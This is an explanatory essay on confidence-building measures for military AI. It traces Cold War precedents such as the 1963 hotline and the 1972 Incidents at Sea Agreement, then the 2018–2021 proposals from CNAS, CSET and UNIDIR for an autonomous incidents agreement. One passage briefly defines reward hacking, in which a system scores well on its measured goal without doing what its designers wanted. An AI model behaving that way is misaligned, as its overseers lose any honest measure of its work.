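# Confidence-Building Measures for Military AI and the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use

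## What confidence-building measures are and how the Cold War ones worked

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take, without giving up their weapons, to lower the risk of a war neither side intends. Examples include advance notice of a military exercise, a standing dialogue, and rules for how warships behave when they meet. The idea comes from the Cold War. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at security think tanks proposed extending it to military artificial intelligence because they feared that software could start or widen a war by accident. They drew heavily on a few older agreements, most of them between Washington and Moscow. In February 2023 the United States issued the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

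### Definition and kinds

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as actions by one or more states to "build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict". It separates them from arms control, in which states agree not to develop, hold or use certain weapons. The US–Soviet summit in Moscow in May 1972 produced both. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on strategic arms limited the weapons each side could have. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies' leaders signed at the summit, dealt only with how crews behaved. The terms have not always been used so strictly. The White House (1963), for example, called the new Washington–Moscow hotline a step forward "in arms control and disarmament".

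CNAS borrows a sorting of CBMs into four kinds from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins. It gives no example for each, but they are easy to find:

- **Information-sharing and communication.** The 1963 hotline gave the American and Soviet leaders a direct line for emergencies.
- **Inspection and observers.** The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory.
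- **Rules of the road for military operations.** The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the standard case.
- **Limits on readiness and operations.** Agreements of 1996 and 2005 between India and China discourage troops on their disputed border from using firearms.

The last kind comes closest to arms control, since it restricts what forces may do, though still not what they may have.

### The 1963 hotline

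Talks on accidental war took nine years to produce an agreement. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958 reached no conclusion. By mid-1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted better communication between leaders, but each had included the idea in a draft treaty on general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States offered a list of risk-reducing measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time. They agreed on one, a communications link, and Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set it up in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

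The link carried text, not voice. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with teleprinters at each end and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington in English, so the receiving side translated them. The two governments exchanged equipment so that each could print the other's alphabet. Messages were encrypted, and each side prepared the keying tapes for decoding its own messages and delivered them through the other's embassy in its capital. Each government also agreed to keep its end running at all hours and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

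Washington wanted the hotline kept for emergencies, especially military crises moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. It used the line during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to keep Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again during the 1973 war. The two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. After the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), leaders could send maps and charts by fax. The repeated use and upgrades show that both sides found the hotline worth keeping, but nobody can really know whether it ever stopped a war.

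### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft from each side made threatening passes over the other's vessels. The United States proposed talks in spring 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

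Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out the main terms of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them, and had to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching them. Ships had to stay clear of the other navy's formations and of vessels launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Surveillance ships could still follow a fleet, but they had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision and could not endanger or embarrass the ships they were watching.

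Other terms covered how crews signaled their intentions. Ships raised a signal when they were about to launch aircraft or when submarines were exercising nearby. Each navy had to broadcast a warning three to five days before any action likely to endanger shipping or aircraft. For ordinary encounters the two sides used the International Code of Signals, and in 1974 they added their own code for matters it did not cover, such as announcing that a ship was towing survey equipment. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), which told American crews how to apply the rules, describes how a captain sends a prefix meaning that the next signal groups come from the shared code, then the message, by flag, flashing light or radio.

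After an incident, the two navies dealt with each other directly. The American side passed its complaint to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet side used the American attaché in Moscow. The 2008 instruction stresses that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests". Crews had to send a first report promptly and a full written one within fifteen working days, with a chronology, a chart and, if possible, film. The instruction recommends filming with part of the reporting ship in the foreground, because close-ups taken for intelligence purposes don't show distance. Officers from both navies then argued over the reports at a yearly meeting.

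Much of the accord's effect came from its yearly review meeting. The first, in May 1973, produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. The hardest test came in 1980, as Winkler (2022) describes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The Chief of Naval Operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could then call the accord broken and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the right place to seek redress. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish outings outside Moscow.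 Its hosts were somewhat hurt and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Three years later John Lehman, by then Secretary of the Navy, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American pilots joined up on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. In 1985, in remarks quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He ran one of the two navies, so he was not a neutral judge. But US-Soviet relations were poor in the early 1980s, so a general thaw is unlikely to explain the drop.

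The agreement had gaps from the start. It covers submarines only on the surface, and according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. It also sets no minimum distances, which Moscow wanted and the US Navy opposed in favor of general standards of conduct. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the deal was possible only because the Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides would return to the question. Forty-five years later they had not settled it. In April 2016 two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Without a set distance, each side can argue about what "caution and prudence"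 required. Moss also points to a more dangerous ambiguity. American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and the captain has seconds to decide whether a fast, low pass counts.

The reviews have sometimes lapsed for several years, though the two navies met in July 2017 and July 2018. In a later message to its fleet, the U.S. Navy complained that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia and so weakening its position at the consultations, which depend on those reports.

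### The Helsinki measures of 1975

CNAS credits the hotline and the naval agreement with helping to bring about the next step, taken at Helsinki in 1975, when the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe made confidence-building a formal part of European diplomacy. The conference included states from both blocs, and its Final Act was a political commitment, not a treaty. The Act's military measures relied mainly on states telling each other about major manoeuvres in advance, and a state could also invite the others to send observers. A government that knew the date and place of an exercise had less reason to mistake it for the start of an invasion.

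Advance notice of planned exercises does not cover unannounced troop activity. The Vienna Document, a later set of European measures, addresses this through a timed exchange that Raynova describes. A state worried by unusual activity outside another state's normal peacetime locations sends a request giving the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type and place of the activity. The other state must answer within 48 hours. If the first state is not satisfied, it can call for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. The weakness, Raynova notes, is that the procedure starts only after the activity has begun.

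### What the measures relied on

Despite their many disagreements, the two superpowers both wanted to avoid an accidental war. CNAS treats that shared interest as the foundation of the Cold War measures. Cybersecurity has lacked a similar shared interest, and several rounds of talks on rules for cyberspace have produced few effective norms, partly because states could not agree on basic definitions and partly because some did not want limits.

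It also mattered that each side could see what the other did. A ship's crew could see and film a gun turret swinging towards them, so the naval agreement needed no inspectors. The hotline is a partial exception, since it let leaders explain what the other side could not see. But an explanation was useful only to the extent that the other side trusted it, and Moscow could check the 1967 message about fleet movements by tracking the ships itself.

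The services also had a standing channel, through attachés and yearly reviews, for raising complaints without going through the foreign ministries. It kept working in 1980, when political relations were at their worst. According to a review of Winkler's book on the subject, published by Air University, the US Air Force's college system, the navies managed to cooperate partly because of the political tension, not only in spite of it.

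### The later record and the India–China border

Other states copied the models with uneven results. Moscow signed incidents-at-sea agreements with a series of NATO members, and India and Pakistan set up a hotline. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations used its regional forum to pursue measures for the South China Sea, but its practice of deciding by consensus made it hard to turn talks into policy. A study from the National Defense University, a US military college, called the 1972 agreement a success and examined why the Soviet Union had sought it, for possible lessons about American encounters with China. Washington and Beijing signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, but air and naval incidents between them continued.

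The border agreements between India and China are the clearest case of confidence-building measures that failed at their main purpose but may still have been useful. They were meant to prevent escalation along the Line of Actual Control, the de facto frontier in the Himalayas, but in 2020 the two countries' troops fought there and soldiers died. CNAS judges that the agreements "likely reduced the death toll" because both sides generally kept to the norm against firearms set in 1996 and 2005.

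CNAS is right to say "likely", because nobody can know how the clash would have gone without those agreements. Commanders may have held their fire for other reasons, such as fear of a wider war between nuclear powers. But their restraint took the particular form that the agreements had laid down, and each side could tell at once whether the other was keeping to it, which supports the CNAS reading. If that reading is correct, a CBM can still limit a conflict after fighting has started, even if it failed to prevent the fighting.

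### Why military AI raised the same worry

AI gave researchers new reasons to fear an accidental war. One that CNAS describes is that machine-learning systems, which learn from examples, can do very well in tests and then fail badly when conditions change. Armed forces have few examples of the events that matter most to them, especially nuclear attacks. Competition makes this worse, because a military that expects its rival to field a system first may cut its own testing short.

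If machines on both sides react faster than people can follow, a small mistake may grow into a battle before any commander can step in. Some American writers call this prospect "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity". Forces can drift towards such a war without any government wanting it, if each side fears being the slower one.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces it to a gap between how good a tool is and how good its users believe it to be. Users tend to overestimate a technology when it is new, and they stop looking for errors. Trusting a calculator with a restaurant bill does little harm, but trusting an algorithm that identifies missile launches, trained on too little data, could do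 enormous harm. Nuclear warning systems had a history of false alarms well before anyone added machine learning to them. Time pressure makes the bias worse because people fall back on quick judgement. The gap can close or even reverse as tools improve and users learn their limits, so the article treats the danger as greatest in the early years of adoption.

The worry closest to the naval precedent is doubt about intent. If an autonomous vessel, one that operates without further human intervention once activated, fires on a foreign patrol boat, the other government has to decide whether the shot was a deliberate signal, a malfunction, or the result of the vessel following its programming in a situation its programmers never imagined. CNAS contrasts this with a human crew, which can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Its claim that AI cannot grasp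 such broad guidance described the systems of 2021 and is now dated. The doubt about intent remains, because a more capable machine's actions may be no easier for another ship's crew to interpret. If the vessel's radio link is down, its own commanders may be unable to recall it even after they realise what it has done.

Outsiders cannot inspect a machine's code, but they can watch what it does, much as sailors in 1972 could see where another ship's guns were pointing without knowing the captain's orders. Because of this similarity, CNAS suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement.

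## The first proposals for military AI, 2018 to 2020

Researchers warned about an AI arms race for several years before they proposed much to do about it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) recounts that in 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling a global race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In a 2017 article, Elsa Kania, a CNAS fellow who studies the Chinese military, wrote about AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the world's best Go players at least a decade earlier than expected. In September 2018, CNAS promoted an article about the danger of a "flash war" (CNAS, 2018). Battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges can use to halt trading when algorithms move a price too quickly.

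Meserole, a Brookings Institution researcher, complained that most work on military AI dealt narrowly with autonomous weapons and that only Michael Horowitz and a handful of others had asked how AI would affect relations between great powers. Meserole expected a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, and he suggested ways to soften it.

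The arms race label also gave little guidance on what to do. Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a discrete thing like a fighter jet. Governments can't count algorithms the way they count missiles. Michael Klare noted in the Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) that AI and cyber operations are harder to quantify and monitor than the weapons older treaties limited. Measures on conduct and openness looked more practical than limits on numbers.

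### Accidents that deterrence does not prevent

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) for an American defence establishment that wanted technological superiority over every rival. He accepted the reasons for wanting it but argued that it would not make the country safe from accidents, because superiority helps to deter attacks but does not prevent malfunctions. New military technology also spreads soon after its invention, often to states that spend less on safety, so a growing number of complicated systems can interact. Danzig concluded that pursuing superiority would increase the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody could reliably estimate.

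He considered the usual safeguard of keeping "humans in the loop" to be "of little and declining benefit". Other researchers soon made human control over nuclear launch one of their main proposals.

Danzig wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that fail without disaster and recover quickly. He cited insecure computer networks as an example of how expensive it is to add control after everyone depends on a technology. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own systems, because an AI system or a pathogen that another country released by accident could harm the United States too. For this he listed agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, all in general terms and for synthetic biology as well as AI.

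### What rivals might share

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania turned that general idea into a sequence of steps. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a December 2019 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, they asked which measures might suit the United States, China and Russia. A month later they summarised their case in an article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*. It opens with an imagined accident in which Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to field by 2027, loses its way and enters another state's waters.

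The steps run roughly from easy to hard. Governments would first agree on definitions and explain what shapes their design and use of military AI. Researchers would review the published literature together and work on selected topics, such as how to verify autonomous vehicles. Non-official experts would hold Track II dialogues, which commit no government, and officials would join some of the talks, known as Track 1.5. The proposed technical agenda included reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured goal without doing what its designers wanted, and robustness, meaning reliable performance when conditions change.

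Later steps would involve governments more directly. Imbrie and Kania wanted common methods for testing and evaluation, which armed forces could eventually discuss with each other. They also wanted AI added to existing US–China and US–Russia talks on nuclear and cyber issues. If all this went well, the countries might share failsafe mechanisms. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed the lock and offered to share it during the Cold War.

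Gupta (2020), in a summary of the brief, discusses how each country weighs false alarms against missed threats. Two militaries with equally accurate software could behave very differently if one would rather investigate ten false alarms than miss one real attack. Gupta also describes a possible revival of the Open Skies idea for AI, and cites the joint American–Soviet Apollo–Soyuz space mission as proof that rivals can do scientific work together.

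### Software that advises commanders

*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examined AI that supports military decisions. Such software sorts surveillance images, predicts what an adversary will do or helps to select targets, and a human makes the final choice. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, but most had ignored these tools, and no multilateral process covered them. Militaries also tended to test them less strictly than weapons because they did not think of them as weapons.

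Having a human make the final decision protects less than it seems to. Some users trust automated advice too much, which is known as automation bias, while others reject good advice because a machine gave it. The advice can also be wrong in ways the user can't see. Researchers altered a plastic turtle so that an image classifier identified it as a rifle, and an enemy could try similar tricks on intelligence software. Automated systems can also trigger one another. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", trading algorithms helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off US stocks within minutes.

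The most useful point in the early proposals was that a conflict can escalate without anyone choosing it if commanders rely on software they don't fully understand. Arms control has usually assumed that somebody chooses to escalate, so it has treated accidents as a matter of safety and escalation as a matter of stability. The risk of unchosen escalation is also the strongest reason for borrowing from the Cold War measures.

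Persi Paoli and colleagues thought a new treaty on military AI was unlikely in the near future and looked for voluntary steps. States could publish their AI strategies, testing procedures and methods for legal review of new systems, without having to publish the results of the reviews. Shared technical standards could help in a crisis, because one government could tell another that a system met a standard both knew. The researchers also outlined a certification process that included attacks by a friendly "red team" and continued after a system entered service. For scientists, they suggested prizes, conferences and perhaps a neutral research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

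They acknowledged that contacts between governments would remain ad hoc, because military AI had no treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention, under which members exchange information. They thought the relationships formed at such meetings would often matter more than what people discussed there.

### Adapting the Cold War model

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) studied the conditions that had produced Cold War confidence-building measures in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Orbis*. They concluded that similar measures would probably fail unless states adapted them to the present.

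They supported such measures anyway because states cannot be sure how a new military technology changes the unwritten rules of warfare until someone has used it in combat, and international dialogue could help them learn faster. This gives confidence-building a somewhat different job than it had in 1972. The American and Soviet navies already knew what a dangerous encounter looked like because their ships had been colliding for years. In 2020 no two militaries had comparable experience with AI, so their officers would have had to discuss incidents that had not yet happened.

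### The race to the bottom

Most of these works share the argument that competition can cut testing short, and that each side, unable to see how carefully the other is testing, assumes the worst. On this account, both sides then deploy systems that fail more often, and when those systems meet, a failure on one side creates an emergency for the other. Persi Paoli and colleagues called this a possible "race to the bottom". Imbrie and Kania also feared that militaries would rush out unsafe or untested systems to gain an advantage.

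If the argument is right, rivals can gain from an exchange even when they distrust each other, because evidence that the other side tests properly removes one reason to hurry. Persi Paoli and colleagues hoped that states would stop talking about winning a race and compete to build more reliable and explainable systems, with a few like-minded states setting standards that others could copy. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* denies that an AI arms race exists but warns that a military that believes it is in one may still cut corners.

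There was little evidence that militaries were hurrying to adopt AI. Imbrie and Kania noted that Russia had experimented with unmanned systems in Syria and fielded some, but they acknowledged that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing might slow adoption. Large armed forces have many reasons to adopt new software slowly, and fear of a rival is only one of the pressures on them. *Machine Failing* (2024), a later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software. A military can have those flaws without facing a rival, so reassurance from abroad would not remove them. Better testing methods might remove them, but such methods are harder to share with a rival than reassurance is.

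### Whether better testing arms a rival

Imbrie and Kania acknowledged that cooperation on safety may make a competitor's machine learning more reliable, which could let the competitor deploy it "more quickly and effectively". For example, a targeting system that rarely misidentifies tanks is safer for bystanders and also more effective as a weapon.

How much this matters depends on what the rival would do without help. A military that keeps a system in the laboratory until it works would field it sooner if someone improved its testing. A military that would field the system anyway would gain little time and have fewer accidents. Imbrie and Kania left open how sensitive different countries are to unreliable weapons, although much of the question depends on it. The race-to-the-bottom argument assumes that militaries are hasty, which would weaken the objection somewhat. If they are in fact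 cautious, the objection is stronger, but there is also less of a race to prevent.

What the two sides exchange also matters. Publishing a testing policy or telling a rival that a drone has malfunctioned does little to improve the rival's weapons, but sharing a method for making image recognition work reliably in bad weather or despite enemy deception improves them directly. Imbrie and Kania included robustness on their proposed agenda for unofficial talks, so their own objection applied to part of their programme.

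The permissive action link is an attractive precedent because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful or accurate, though it may affect strategy a little, since a government that trusts its locks may feel freer to move weapons closer to the front. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same precedent in a later debate. It isn't clear that AI has many equivalents. An emergency stop for a drone is fairly close to a lock, but a "supervisory algorithm", another of Imbrie and Kania's suggestions, might help the drone complete its mission by catching errors.

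The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has warned that Track II dialogues might spread information about building systems with offensive uses. Imbrie and Kania wanted precautions against technology transfer and espionage, and recommended small first exchanges to see whether the other side reciprocated. In 2025, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues identified four risks of working with a rival and checked each proposed research area against them (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The earlier proposals needed a comparable test but had none. The risk of leaks is a good reason to be selective, but it is a weak objection to notification, published policies or talks about how to handle an accident.

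### Chinese concerns and unofficial talks

Chinese scholars shared some of the American worries about AI and stability. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai described competition in AI among China, Russia, the United States and other powers. She thought the world was entering, or had perhaps already entered, a new cold war driven by the technology. Her essay does not show what the Chinese military would have agreed to.

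The United States and China did not mean quite the same thing by AI safety. Imbrie and Kania found that the Chinese approach covered the reliability and "controllability" of systems but also their effect on social stability, which democratic governments were not treating as part of the subject. This difference helps explain why Imbrie and Kania put common definitions first. They also insisted that talks with China address its use of facial recognition against Uighurs, which would have made the talks more honest and probably more difficult.

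Some unofficial exchanges were evidently under way by January 2020, when Imbrie and Kania complained that no single US government office appeared to keep track of them. Officials might therefore not know what American experts had discussed with foreign counterparts, or which ideas were ready for formal negotiation. Imbrie and Kania recommended regular contact between the official and unofficial tracks, and an assessment of whether each dialogue produced results.

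### The institutes and their funders

These proposals came from a small circle of people, so where the four works agree, they are not independent findings. Scharre directed the CNAS technology programme and hosted the launch of Danzig's report, at which officials from two US government research agencies also spoke. Kania held a CNAS fellowship while writing for CSET. Horowitz directed Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, where Kahn also worked. In March 2021 Scharre chaired a CNAS panel on confidence-building measures with Horowitz, Helen Toner of CSET and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR.

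Much of the money came from Western governments and foundations. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft funded the UNIDIR programme, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supported two expert workshops, one of which RAND hosted. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for a two-year Atlantic Council project on "rules of the road" among great powers, which produced Manning (2020), *Emerging Technologies*. The US Air Force's research office and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon social science programme, helped fund a later article by Horowitz and Kahn. None of the four main works had a Chinese or Russian author, although the proposals in all four needed Chinese or Russian cooperation to succeed.

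### Where the proposals agreed

Dialogue between rivals was the most common proposal and the least demanding. Imbrie and Kania, the UNIDIR paper and the *Orbis* article all recommended it, and Danzig's call to work with opponents implied it. Like Imbrie and Kania, the UNIDIR paper called for common testing standards and more openness about national policy, but it was more specific about which documents a government should publish. Danzig and the UNIDIR paper both proposed norms.

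Other ideas appeared in only one proposal. Imbrie and Kania suggested the permissive action link model, and UNIDIR suggested the CERN-style laboratory and continuous certification. Danzig put agreed reporting systems first on his list for cooperation with opponents, but neither Imbrie and Kania's article nor UNIDIR's suggestions for exchanges between governments included them. The omission is surprising because much of the 1972 naval agreement's success came from prompt reports and yearly arguments over them. CNAS returned to the naval agreement as a model in its January 2021 report, which weighed each measure's benefits and drawbacks separately.

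## The 2021 list of measures and the proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote the January 2021 CNAS report after workshops in Washington, at Oxford and Stanford, and online. They discussed about a dozen measures, two of them on nuclear weapons. They called the measures "preliminary concepts" for further study and said they were not advocating any of them. Two months later, however, Horowitz referred to them at a CNAS event as "the recommendations we laid out".

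### Norms, talks and a code of conduct

The simplest measure is for a government to announce how it will and won't use military AI, and hope that others copy it. Horowitz and Scharre treated the Pentagon's recently adopted AI principles as an early example. They admitted that stating a principle is much easier than making a bureaucracy follow it. Still, an official who wants to hold back an unsafe project can point to the document, and a foreign government that believes it learns that senior people have at least thought about the risks. But a state that talks about AI ethics while using AI to repress its own citizens loses credibility, and if other governments don't object, the norm weakens too.

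Direct talks between armed forces would be more practical. If one side sent an autonomous vehicle into a contested area where the other side's forces operate, the other side could ask what the vehicle will do, and its owners could say what to expect. The officers would talk in private, so they would have less need to look tough for an audience at home, and they could reply to each other in a way that press statements don't allow. But such talks are hardest to arrange when trust is low, which is when they matter most. Horowitz and Scharre answered that rivals have held such talks before, and the naval review of 1980 supports this.

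China may be a harder case than the Soviet Union was. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart wrote that Beijing seems to treat military contact as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. On that view, Beijing has reason to cut off contact when relations worsen. Washington and Beijing had not been using the kind of links that Washington and Moscow kept open during the Cold War, though he saw some recent progress at the highest levels.

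Horowitz and Scharre also listed Track II dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts. These talks can't achieve much directly, but some of the experts later take government jobs and bring what they learned with them.

A code of conduct would go further than any of these measures. States would agree on written principles for adopting military AI, probably without legal force, and could include almost any other measure on the list. If the major powers would not join, a group of like-minded countries could still adopt one. Horowitz and Scharre worried that a vague code might use up the political energy that more specific measures needed. Disagreements over wording could also lead states to set up competing forums, as they arguably had over cyberspace. The two also worried that a country that held back a weapon because it trusted the code would be exposed if a rival ignored it, and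 they thought democracies more likely to keep their word. They therefore expected states to prefer a loose code that no country would rely on enough to be hurt if others broke it. Such a code would give rivals little reason to change their plans.

### Testing and shared research

Several measures address the fear that competition will lead militaries to cut testing short. Leaders could say publicly, alone or together, that they expect strict testing of military AI. Such statements would require almost no resources and give testers inside the bureaucracy some backing. Horowitz and Scharre answered the possible criticism that too much testing discourages experimentation by arguing that experiments are how militaries find faults and that testing improves weapons. They accepted that deciding how much to test is harder in wartime, when delays lead to deaths.

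They also thought that a country that lied about its testing would not harm countries that told the truth. That seems right in peacetime, when countries benefit from testing their own systems carefully. It is less clear in a crisis, because a government that believed a rival's false assurance might move slowly while the rival fielded its system.

Like the UNIDIR researchers, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments publish how they test military AI. The United States already took a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct strict reviews without publishing its own reviews of specific weapons. Horowitz and Scharre also discussed common testing standards, which could build on civilian ones. Nobody could enforce such standards or check that a military was meeting them, but they would give like-minded states something specific to support together.

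Under the mildest proposal in this group, civilian scientists from rival countries would work together on AI safety without the armed forces, and the habit of cooperation might spread. But knowledge about AI is general, so a method that makes a civilian system reliable may also make a weapon reliable.

Openness, common standards and joint research may all help a rival test better and so field better weapons, an objection Imbrie and Kania had already acknowledged. Horowitz and Scharre suggested limiting this risk by publishing only how the testing bureaucracy works and by choosing narrow topics for joint research. They did not settle whether an adversary's AI is more dangerous when it is reliable or when it is unreliable. They wrote that each country would have to weigh that for itself, and the answer probably differs between a logistics program and a missile.

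At the CNAS panel of 5 March 2021, Helen Toner of CSET suggested a measure that avoids this objection. *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) is the transcript. Toner called it an "open secret" that machine learning that did well at recommending films did terribly where mistakes mattered. She asked why the United States didn't tell Russia and China plainly that nobody's systems were ready for the battlefield. Her assessment of the technology dates from 2021, but the idea doesn't depend on it. Admitting what your own tests can't establish doesn't help a rival with its testing, and it gives the rival less reason to hurry.

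Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the problem better than outsiders supposed, and that the best evidence was how few risky systems it had deployed. Scharre thought the engineers understood it, but the message he heard from senior leaders was to go faster and work out the testing later. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, published its long final report that week, and it gave both of them some support. Horowitz and Scharre had both advised on it. The report discussed several confidence-building measures and warned at length about testing, but Toner's contacts in Europe and in campaign groups had mostly noticed the chapters urging the Pentagon to speed up.

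### Marking machines and closing areas

Two other measures concern the places where autonomous systems meet foreign forces. States could mark such systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal that shows how autonomous they are. Militaries already signal to each other in the field, for instance when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. Other forces can see the missiles, but they can't tell from a light whether a boat is really steering itself. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that marking would work only if states had strong reasons to be truthful and little to gain from deception. Alternatively, states could use the type of vehicle to indicate autonomy, much as some types of aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others can't.

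States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries both claim, so that fewer machines meet by surprise. But clashes are most dangerous where governments disagree about who owns what, and a government that withdraws its drones from such an area may appear to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre thought closed areas would work best where both sides already acknowledge a dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart. Many of the places where the measure would be most useful don't meet those conditions. China, for example, has generally treated the islands it claims in the South China Sea as indisputably its own.

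### What the incidents agreement would contain

Horowitz and Scharre's longest non-nuclear proposal was for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for encounters between autonomous military systems, mainly at sea and in the air. Uncrewed vehicles had already caused disputes between governments. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019.

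The proposal avoids the difficulty of inspecting a machine's code. At the March discussion, Toner described research on tools that could check one property of a system without revealing anything else to the inspector, as a sniffer dog at an airport checks a suitcase without opening it. She thought the research was promising for the years to come but saw no good method yet. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, another panelist, thought states shouldn't wait until they could verify everything before reducing risks, because that would take years.

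Compliance with rules about conduct can be checked without inspecting software. If two navies agree that their uncrewed boats will stay 500 metres from each other's ships, an ordinary radar can show within minutes whether a boat is complying. The navy tracking the boat doesn't need to know whether it is controlled by a neural network, a simple timer or a sailor on shore. The wording matters a great deal, as Horowitz and Scharre noted. A rule that a boat must "assess hostile intent carefully" couldn't be checked by radar, because the assessment happens inside the software.

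The proposed agreement drew on the 1972 naval agreement and on maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century and developed fully among European states between the 15th and 19th centuries. Prize law governed which vessels the captains of warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) could attack, how ships should mark themselves, how much force to use, what to do with the cargo and how to provide for the crew's safety. Captains needed such rules because their governments couldn't reach them at sea. An uncrewed vessel that has lost its radio link is in much the same position, but it can't use common sense as a captain could when the rules don't fit.

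Ideally, the rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that a side that broke them would hurt itself. A few of the laws of war work this way. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire teach the enemy to shoot people who really are surrendering. An army that takes no prisoners gives its opponents a reason to fight to the death.

The main candidate for a self-enforcing rule about autonomous systems was a "shoot-second posture". A country would announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will return fire. Other navies would then have a good reason not to shoot at them, and if every navy adopted the same policy, no autonomous ship would start a battle. A government could adopt the policy without negotiating. Horowitz and Scharre compared this to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that everyone else do the same, which works as long as everyone wants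 to avoid a crash.

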